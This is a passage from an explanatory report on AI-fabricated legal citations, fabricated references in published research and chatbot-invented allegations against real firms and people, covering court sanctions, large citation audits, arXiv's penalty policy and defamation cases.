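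ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the two attorneys eventually admitted that AI use by their brief writers was "probable" and that they hadn't checked the citations. The court fined each of them $2,500, suspended both from practising before it for six months, and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. The judges again wrote that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

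The largest sum Vaquill found for a case involving a US lawyer was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. There, somebody had removed the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up.

A lawyer can also lose the right to practise, though invented cases are rarely the whole reason. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases in a suit against the city. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal judge gave her months to produce the cases. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include the four, then brought three different cases to a hearing before admitting that she had used AI.

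The judge fined Wilson $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing. The complaint against her covered five client matters, including a roofing dispute that ended with a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. Her suspension is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for four fake citations alone.

Candour affects the penalty partly because a federal judge in New York who raises a Rule 11 violation without a request from the other side must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. Castel explained that sloppy research alone would not have met that standard, but that Schwartz met it by staying silent about his failure to find *Varghese* and giving a misleading account of his research. If Schwartz had confessed in March, the case for penalising him would have been much weaker.

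If the other side seeks a penalty under Rule 11, the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, which can prevent the penalty. The rule also limits penalties to what is needed to deter a repeat, so a lawyer who has admitted the mistake and changed how they work may need a smaller one. An early admission also reduces the harm, because nobody has to keep searching for the cited cases.

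When a lawyer admits to citing fake cases, the admission has to be complete. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but cited more nonexistent cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

It is hard to say how much leniency an honest lawyer can expect. Judges sometimes say they would have been kinder to a more candid lawyer, but nobody can test that. Lawyers who correct a mistake quickly may never appear in a published decision, so Charlotin's database probably overrepresents cover-ups. Still, courts in New York, Texas and California have all advised candor, and no case here suggests that denial helped.

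### What clients lose

Clients can lose part of their case through no fault of their own. In *State v. Smith*, an appeal of a criminal conviction, the Nebraska court struck the invented citations from the brief, along with the arguments that went with them. In January 2026, a court in Tel Aviv dismissed a claim after a lawyer cited an invented case, according to Charlotin's list.

A client can also lose a lawyer partway through a case. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides filed citations invented by AI, according to the law firm Steptoe. In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years. Both sides then needed new lawyers. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from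 representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after the lawyer relied on fictitious citations in three filings.

People who represent themselves bear the penalty that a lawyer would otherwise face, as well as the client's loss. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and ordered them to pay costs, after finding two fabricated cases. In January 2026, a judge in Texas recommended permanently dismissing a self-represented plaintiff's suit against the healthcare company Banner Health. Charlotin's entries don't show whether either person had a sound claim, and some suits, like Mata's, would have failed anyway.

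Other clients suffer little harm. The family in *Lnu* won their appeal despite the fake citations. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win because they were right on the merits. Courts also seem to try not to punish clients for their lawyers' mistakes. The federal judge in Ohio, for example, declined to hold Wilson's client in contempt. But a judge who must ignore the fabricated parts of a brief can rule only on the rest.

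### The cost to opponents and courts

A chatbot can invent a case citation in seconds, but proving that the case doesn't exist takes longer. The opposing lawyer has to look it up, try other spellings and databases in case of a typing error, and explain the problem to the judge. The judge or a clerk usually repeats the search. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers searched for the cited cases, then Judge Castel did, and the clerk of another court had to confirm that *Varghese* was not one of its rulings.

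Opponents don't always get this money back. Avianca's lawyers didn't ask for it. Robert (2026) reports in *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* that several courts have criticised lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in the other side's filings, and that judges in at least two cases refused to award legal fees.

This seems partly fair, since a lawyer ought to read the cases cited against a client. But it makes the victim of a fabrication pay for catching it. A litigant with little money may not be able to afford the extra hours of legal work, particularly if the opponent can generate another brief for free.

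Checking AI-generated citations takes time that judges could have spent on other people's cases. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo, Texas, is one of the busiest in the country, complains of "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". She was penalising a lawyer whose brief contained only one real case, which had come from the opposing side.

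None of these sources measures how many hours courts and opposing lawyers spend dealing with fabrications. As a rough estimate, if the court and the opposing lawyers spent a combined 20 hours on each of the 1,492 US decisions, the total would be about 30,000 hours, or the working year of perhaps 15 people. That is small for a whole legal system, but it excludes every fabrication that people resolved without a written decision.

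### When a court repeats the error

A false citation does the most damage when it gets into a ruling, because a ruling changes someone's legal position. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia divorce case, the winning side's lawyer supplied the invented cases, and in 2025 an appeals court threw out the order that relied on them. The wife had to appeal to get a decision based on real law, and someone who couldn't afford an appeal would have remained bound by the order.

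Judges' own offices can also introduce errors. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes, such as quotations that didn't appear in the cited sources. Both later told the Senate that a staff member had used AI (ChatGPT in one office, Perplexity in the other) and that the drafts had been issued before the usual review. Charlotin's list also includes a January 2026 decision in which the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, dealt with a judge's use of four invented cases.

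Errors by prosecutors are also worrying, because courts tend to trust prosecutors and defendants may face prison. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer during an internet search. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

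Fabricated text can appear in evidence as well as in legal argument. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

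When a judge names an invented case to condemn it, the name and citation enter legal databases as part of a real decision. UNC Law Library examines how those databases represent invented cases. A search for *Varghese* today returns many results, which could mislead a careless researcher. Castel also worried that someone might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is real.

### Do penalties deter?

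Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would teach lawyers not to repeat the mistake. Willison (2025) later called this hope naive. Vaquill lists four US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Courts could fine and suspend lawyers throughout this period.

The rise in filings that cite invented cases doesn't prove that penalties fail, because the number of people using AI grew as well. Suppose 1,000 lawyers draft briefs with a chatbot one year and 5% of them file a brief that cites an invented case. That makes 50 filings. If 20,000 lawyers use a chatbot two years later and only 1% file such a brief, there are 200 filings, four times as many even though the rate fell by four-fifths.

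Growth in AI use probably can't explain everything. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Use was already so common in 2025 that it had little room to spread within this group, though each associate may be using it for more tasks.

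Detection has improved too. Charlotin started his database only in April 2025, so he had to search for earlier cases and probably missed some. He now gets referrals and uses software to extract decisions. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know what to look for. In early 2023, a lawyer might have got away with citing an invented case because nobody expected one.

The fall in new cases during 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Penalties may have made lawyers more careful, but better models would also reduce fabrications, even if nobody checked anything.

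There are reasons to expect the deterrent to be weak. Penalties are uncertain, and often small. Langham (2026) breaks down the US entries in Charlotin's database, for lawyers and everyone else together:

| Year | US entries | Monetary sanctions | Disciplinary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to a penalty, so the real drop is probably smaller than it looks. Judges also disagree about how to respond to fake citations. UIC Law Library describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

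Deterrence also works only on people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he didn't think ChatGPT could invent a case, and a bigger fine would not have changed that. This excuse is much less believable now, and the court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, in an opinion by Chief Judge Elrod, no longer accepted ignorance as a defence. But a lawyer may know that chatbots fabricate in general and still trust a particular answer, especially just before a deadline.

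The best evidence on whether such rules work would come from comparing similar courts. If invented citations fell faster in Florida after its 2026 rule than in neighbouring states without one, that would suggest the rule helped. Researchers would have to check a random sample of filings in each state, because a new rule could make judges look harder and find more invented citations.

Penalties probably have less effect on self-represented litigants, who account for most of the US entries, than on lawyers. These litigants have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. In January 2026, a federal judge in Montana took a more direct approach, ordering a self-represented man to file a paper copy of the source for every authority he cited. A determined or careless person can still attach a fake, as Schwartz and LoDuca did, but Castel could tell theirs was fake as soon as he read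 it.

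## What audits of published research show

Courts find invented citations one filing at a time, usually because a judge or an opponent checked. Researchers can survey published papers much more thoroughly, because papers list their references in a fairly standard form and public databases record most of the works they could cite. A small team with software can therefore check millions of references, including those that nobody has complained about.

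### 2.5 million biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published an audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers archived in PubMed Central and published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team identified fabricated references in an archive of papers. Most references in the archive carry an identifier that should lead to a record of the cited paper. The team's software fetched this record and compared it with the details printed in the citing paper. It ignored harmless differences and, for the remaining mismatches, searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. The team treated the mismatch as a wrong identifier if the work turned up in any of these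 searches, and counted the reference as fabricated if it did not.

Of the 97.1 million references they checked, 4,046 were fabricated, spread over 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. The worst example the team describes is a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references were invented. Each invented reference fit the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

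The team estimated that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be genuine. These false positives can't explain the rise, because if they occurred at a steady rate, they would make up a much larger share of the few references flagged in 2023 than of the many flagged in 2026, and removing them would make the rise steeper. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, called the findings serious but said the letter gave too little detail about its methods.

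The audit probably missed far more fabrications than it wrongly counted. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if a person or a publisher's software had attached another paper's identifier to it. A reader made a similar point in a comment below Retraction Watch's article. The reader had found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for reference lists that paired the authors "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", but the comment gives details of only one.

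Topaz's team could not determine who or what invented the references. The rate of fabricated references began to climb steeply in mid-2024, and the team attributes the timing partly to how long journals take to publish papers written with chatbots. But that delay is only 100 to 200 days, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so researchers must also have taken a while to start using chatbots for references. Paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts and can use chatbots themselves, may account for some of the rise. Eleven papers in one surgical journal had the same two main authors, with 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria.

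### Counting an excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered more fields and counted differently. They gathered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three host preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth was a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

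The audit's software looked up each title in two large databases and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news stories, and corrected titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search matched some of the rest.

A reference that was still unmatched might be fabricated, or it might be a real work that the databases don't cover. Papers written before ChatGPT also had unmatched references, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as the normal level of error and count only the increase above it.

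Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 references were unmatched before chatbots and 140 are unmatched now. The estimate of fabricated references is the extra 40, but nobody can tell which 40 of the 140 they are. If *u*₀ is the old rate and *u* is the new one, the chance that a particular unmatched reference is fabricated is:

(*u* − *u*₀) ÷ *u*

In this example, an unmatched reference picked at random has a 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%, chance of being fabricated. An editor who accused the citing author of fabricating it would be wrong about 71% of the time. Statisticians use much the same method for heatwaves, estimating how many more people died than usual without knowing which deaths the heat caused.

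| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for all of 2025. Their data stop in August, so the last four months are a projection. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they scaled up from a sample.

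The estimate also depends on the normal level of error staying the same. If authors began to cite more real works that databases don't list, such as technical reports on new AI models, the excess would grow without any fabrication. Zhao and colleagues have evidence that chatbots are involved. Unmatched references were more common in arXiv subfields and individual papers whose abstracts had more of the vocabulary typical of AI writing. But the correlation across subfields was moderate (0.44), and the fields that use chatbots most may also cite the most unlisted material.

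Other features of the method would make the estimate too low. The software checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed. It also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabricated title could pass once enough authors had copied it.

Topaz's and Zhao's teams both examined PubMed Central, but Zhao's rate of fabricated references is about 20 times higher. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper, so its figure for late 2025 works out to roughly 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao's 0.27%. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz's team left out references without identifiers, which ought to include most fabrications. Zhao's figure may also include some real works that are hard to find. The true rate is probably between the two.

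### How 17% became 0.14%

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers, since withdrawn, found that 17% of citations led nowhere. It is a reason for caution about how such figures are produced. A reader asked how that figure fitted with the audit's own breakdown of errors, and İlter went back to the data.

The original software garbled identifiers when it read the PDF files, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained a third of all the references.

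İlter traced what had happened to each of the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged:

| What the flagged citation was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work, confirmed automatically on the second attempt | 652 |
| Not a reference at all, probably a scrap of a table, caption or broken line | 208 |
| A real work with a faulty identifier, a non-academic source, or an item the software couldn't check | 42 |
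| An unclear item that needed review by hand, which found no fabrication | 37 |

For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, which mark where each reference begins and ends. This produced 9,281 references from all 50 papers. The new software looked up each identifier, then searched for the title if necessary. It recorded a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found", so a temporary database outage could no longer make a real paper look invented.

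The software confirmed 8,645 references. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful ones and concluded that 13 were fabricated, or 0.14% of the 9,012 academic references that could be checked. Four more remained unresolved, and counting them as fabricated would raise the rate to 0.19%.

Even with clean data, the automatic first pass was poor at finding fabrications. It produced 49 candidates, of which only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the "partial matches" because their titles resembled those of real papers. Publishing the 49 as a count of fabrications would have wrongly included 44 references and left out eight of the 13 fabrications.

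Some of the fabricated references mix real and false details. One cites a real method called REPE but changes the paper's title, authors and conference. Another cites a 2022 study of moral biases in language models, but changes the names of authors Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen to "Ceyda Turan" and "Nora Andersen", and the journal from *Nature Machine Intelligence* to *Patterns*. Both references have identifiers in the correct format for the conference or journal they name. Other fabrications are more obvious, such as a paper credited to "The AI Guy". Two different references also list the same two invented co-authors, which is hard to explain as unrelated human errors.

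### What the correction means for the large audits

Topaz's team and Zhao's avoided most of the mistakes behind the 17%. Topaz's team used references that the archive had already divided into fields, and did not count a reference with a faulty identifier as fabricated if the work existed. Zhao's team read source files for 61% of the arXiv papers and structured records for bioRxiv and SSRN. They extracted references from PDFs for the other arXiv papers, but subtracting the earlier rate largely removes the extraction errors, because software that garbled references in papers from 2021 would also have garbled them in papers from 2025.

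These precautions are less effective against chimeras. Both teams searched for similar titles, so they could have missed a fabrication that closely resembles a real paper. In İlter's sample, such resemblance hid eight of the 13 fabrications.

İlter's 0.14% is also well below the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, although they found higher rates than usual in computer science. İlter's sample of 50 papers is too small to decide between the estimates. Its margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%, lies below 0.39%, but was calculated as if every reference were independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. Without those two papers the rate would be about 0.02%, and with two more like them it would be about 0.25%.

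Two audits of conferences used software to pick out suspicious references, which people then looked up. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology this way. They found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers (0.3%) from 2024 and in 275 (2.6%) from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

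Only 295 of the 2,950 papers the software had flagged contained a fabrication. About 5% of the papers with a single suspicious reference contained one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Software that reads PDFs makes occasional mistakes in many papers but seldom several in the same paper.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found a similar rise on a smaller scale. At the main conference on computing education, they confirmed three fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. They also examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the PDF was correct and the publisher's database had garbled the reference. Because these errors came from structured data, the large audits' reliance on such data doesn't fully protect them from mistakes either.

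All four teams found a sharp recent rise using different methods, so the rise is almost certainly real, but the level is much less certain. None of the teams counted real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, described such citations to Retraction Watch as part of the "bigger and more important problem".

### What moderators and reviewers let through

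arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, by the excess method, which was 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were evidently rejecting bad papers for other reasons, and many fabrications went with them. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through.

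Peer review by journals did little better. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. That figure could be somewhat too high because their method can't identify individual fabrications. Some of the references they tracked may have been real, and authors would have had no reason to remove those.

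Journal prestige offered only limited protection. In PubMed Central, rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and higher in the bottom tenth. Rates in the journals between them ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

Reviewers can miss fabricated references because they concentrate on a paper's argument and results. Sakai and colleagues add that conference reviewers are overloaded and often assess papers outside their specialty. An expert in the field may notice a cited paper they have never heard of, but most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references among dozens of real ones.

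### Whether fabricated references reach patients

The medical literature contains fabricated references. Retraction Watch reported on a librarian who found that 12 of the 14 references in an article about bowel surgery did not exist. Topaz's team found 57% more fabricated references per paper in review articles than in other papers. This matters because busy doctors often read a review instead of the original studies.

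Other authors copy fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 paper on attacking language models, and that at least two real papers cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which Google Scholar lists only because some paper cited them. An author who looks up one of these references may take the entry as proof that the paper is real.

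The evidence for copying within medicine is weaker. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, Topaz states that other papers already cite some of the fabrications and that some "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care", but he doesn't name any of these reviews. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of his co-authors works, repeats the statement without giving an example.

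Any effect on treatment is still hypothetical. Topaz predicted in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that the fake references "will end up in" clinical guidelines. His co-author Laura-Maria Peltonen warned that errors could reach patient care unnoticed if fabricated references enter the evidence. Neither cites a guideline that relied on a fabricated reference or a patient whose treatment changed because of one.

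A properly conducted systematic review should be fairly hard to corrupt with fabricated references. Its authors search for every study on a question, obtain each one and extract the results, which they can't do with a study that doesn't exist. A fabricated reference could more easily support a passing remark in the introduction, or enter with a figure copied from another review.

Less formal reviews are a more likely route. Suppose a review article states that Somnarel, the fictional sleeping pill, rarely causes falls, and cites an invented trial. A committee writing a guideline then repeats the claim and cites the review. The guideline would pass both an existence check and a support check, because the review exists and makes the claim. Somebody would have to look up the review's references to discover that the trial never took place. Correcting the review later would not correct the guideline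 unless somebody remembered that the guideline cited it.

### arXiv's ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. 404 Media quotes him as saying that clear evidence of this "means we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes fabricated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a summary. These authors cannot submit for a year, and after that arXiv will post their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, notes that Dietterich announced the penalty on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

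The blog Economist Writing Every Day objected that the second condition amounts to a lifetime ban on preprints, since the purpose of a preprint is to share work before peer review. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, has since told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes the condition in "a number of cases", depending on the offence, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

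Supporters of strict penalties see a fabricated reference as a sign of wider carelessness. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), the biologist David Sanders asks how anyone can trust authors to scrutinise their data if they won't do the much easier job of checking their references. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher, thinks a one-year ban should be the minimum, because citing an invented work shows that the author never read it.

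Vainker's argument is convincing when the cited paper is wholly invented, but weaker for a chimera, because the author may have read the real paper and then asked a chatbot to format the reference. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can also import a fabricated reference from Google Scholar without using AI. They oppose automatic penalties and would rather give authors software to check their references before submission. But the researchers concede that anyone who imports such a reference hasn't consulted the original source, which is a fault whether or not they used AI.

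The economist Jim Miller, also quoted by Grove, compares a fabricated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. He thinks it does less damage than citing a real source for a claim it doesn't contain, because a nonexistent paper is so obviously wrong. The audits suggest that the error is often not obvious, at least to reviewers. Miller's argument about co-authors is stronger. Economics papers pass back and forth between several people, and a ban on all of them would punish some who never worked on the reference list.

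arXiv typically holds every author responsible, which does give each of them a reason to check. It makes an exception for collaborations of thousands, which it trusts to find and punish the member at fault. Sigurðsson also told CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed as authors, since some submitters add names without permission. A junior researcher on a team of five gets no such exception, even if a senior colleague added the reference the night before submission.

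Enforcement may be a bigger problem than fairness. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson of Northwestern University argues that staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal. If they pursue only a few cases, he adds, authors will have little reason to change. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period. At 30,000 submissions a month, that would be roughly 1,000 extra papers to investigate each month, and investigators would also have to rule out papers whose unmatched references are real.

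arXiv did ban a group of authors in May, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which relays a report from *Nature*. But its nearly 300 volunteer moderators already handle about 1,000 papers a day, and Dietterich said that the AI screening tools it was testing were far from ready for use. In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that it still received 42,000 papers that month.

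The ban could deter people even if it catches few of them, because losing access to arXiv is serious for a physicist or computer scientist. Researchers could test this by repeating Zhao's measurement on papers from before and after May 2026. They would need to compare arXiv with similar collections that have no ban, since better chatbots would reduce fabrications everywhere.

### How few papers get corrected

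When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and publishers may not have known about the problem, so the share without action may have fallen since the letter came out.

Editors also disagree about what to do with papers that contain fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who used to edit two leading medical journals, argued in The Lancet that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They think this would make other authors check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and would otherwise correct it. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, takes a similar view.

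Their approach seems fairer to authors whose results don't depend on the reference, but it is slow because an editor has to judge each paper. Bauchner and Rivara's rule is easier to apply, but it would remove sound clinical data because of a mistake in the introduction, and losing that data could harm patients.

Publishers' policies are closer to Topaz's view. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to their authors and usually rejects those in which more than a small proportion of references are suspicious. PLOS doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which is for the author's institution to investigate. Some publishers act after publication. Grove reports that the British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers in May 2026 over suspected AI-generated references.

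Harsher consequences for retraction could make corrections even rarer. India's main research funder plans to make grant applicants declare any retractions from the past five years, and universities with many retractions will lose marks in the country's official rankings. Sholto David, who is known for finding manipulated images in cancer research, warned in Grove's article that such measures may discourage universities from retracting their own bad papers.

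## False allegations and official decisions based on chatbot answers

A journal can correct a fabricated reference by deleting it, but deleting an allegation that a chatbot invented about a real company or person may not change the minds of people who have already read it.

### The Bard submission

In 2023 the Australian Senate held an inquiry into the consulting industry after a tax scandal at the accounting firm PwC. Four accounting academics sent it a submission calling for stricter regulation. According to HRD's *AI generates false allegations of wrongdoing at KPMG, Deloitte, PwC and EY*, they wanted the inquiry to consider splitting up the big four accounting firms. One of the academics, James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, used Google's chatbot Bard for part of the research. Going Concern's *Academics Let AI Ruthlessly Slander Big 4 Firms* reports that he had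 started using Bard that same week and did not check its answers.

Bard supplied case studies of misconduct that never happened. Information Age describes the main ones:

| Claim in the submission | The facts |
|---|---|
| Deloitte was involved in a financial planning scandal at the bank NAB | There was no such Deloitte scandal |
| The liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed construction company, were suing Deloitte | Deloitte was Probuild's administrator, and nobody was suing it over this |
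| Deloitte audited the café chain Patisserie Valerie | It never did |
| Deloitte was auditing the bank Westpac during a scandal | It never audited Westpac |
| KPMG partners resigned over a wage theft scandal at 7-Eleven | KPMG was not involved |
| KPMG audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal | It never audited the bank |

The Probuild claim resembles a chimeric reference. Probuild really had collapsed and Deloitte had worked on the collapse, so a quick search for the two names might have seemed to confirm the story.

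Guthrie and the three colleagues who put their names to the claims should have checked them. The submission openly cited Bard as a source, which gave the Senate committee a reason to check as well, but the committee published it anyway under parliamentary privilege. This privilege protects people who give evidence to parliament from defamation suits, so that they can criticise powerful firms freely. It also meant that the firms couldn't sue over accusations that were completely false.

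Deloitte's top lawyer instead wrote to the committee, rebutted each claim and asked how it planned to correct the record. KPMG complained that such claims could affect the livelihoods of its more than 10,000 staff, according to *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI*. Guthrie took the blame and apologised, and the false sections were to be removed from the published submission. He maintained that the group's recommendations still stood. He may be right, since the case for regulating the big four doesn't depend on these examples, but the group had included them to persuade senators.

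### Why an allegation is harder to undo

A false allegation is usually harder to disprove than a false citation, which anyone can check by opening the journal volume it names. Deloitte could rebut the claims about audits because it knows whose accounts it has audited. But a person falsely accused of assault has no record showing that nobody ever accused them, and a stranger who searches and finds nothing may conclude that the accusation was covered up.

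A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original answer, but they may have already acted on it and have no reason to search again. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over statements that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the state had never sued the company. According to the complaint, former customers said they had cancelled their contracts after reading about the supposed lawsuit on Google.

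The chatbot may also repeat the allegation after the victim complains. This happened to two related Munich publishing companies in early 2026, according to the judgment of the regional court, LG München I (2026). They say that in January, Google's AI Overviews linked them to subscription scams. Their lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, they say, a search still produced much the same text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. It eventually showed a different summary, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

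That confusion seems to explain the original error. The publishers say both summaries cited a law firm's warning and the accusations came from material about other companies. If so, the citation did not support the accusations.

### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Gemma is a language model that Google lets developers download and build into their own products. In 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, found that it answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with a fabricated allegation and links to fake news articles. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) reports that Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, and told her that all large language models hallucinate.

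Blackburn replied that removing Gemma from one website did nothing about the copies developers already had. She said more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though that figure may count downloads rather than people. Her objection is sound whatever the number, because a company can't change a model others have downloaded as easily as a chatbot that runs on its own computers.

She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not fabricate an allegation when asked the same question. So Google could prevent at least some of these errors, though we can't tell how many from one question. To support her claim that the models are biased against conservatives, she would need evidence that they fabricate fewer allegations when people ask the same questions about Democrats.

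The wording of the question may have contributed. A model that continues text can easily follow "Has she been accused?" with a story in which she has. The Munich searches combined the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", and both summaries began with "Yes". People worried about a company or a politician are likely to phrase their questions this way.

### Three lawsuits

In US law, people who sue for defamation generally must show that a false and damaging statement about them reached somebody else, and that the publisher was at fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

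*Walters v. OpenAI* was an early test of these rules. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The real lawsuit did not involve him. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

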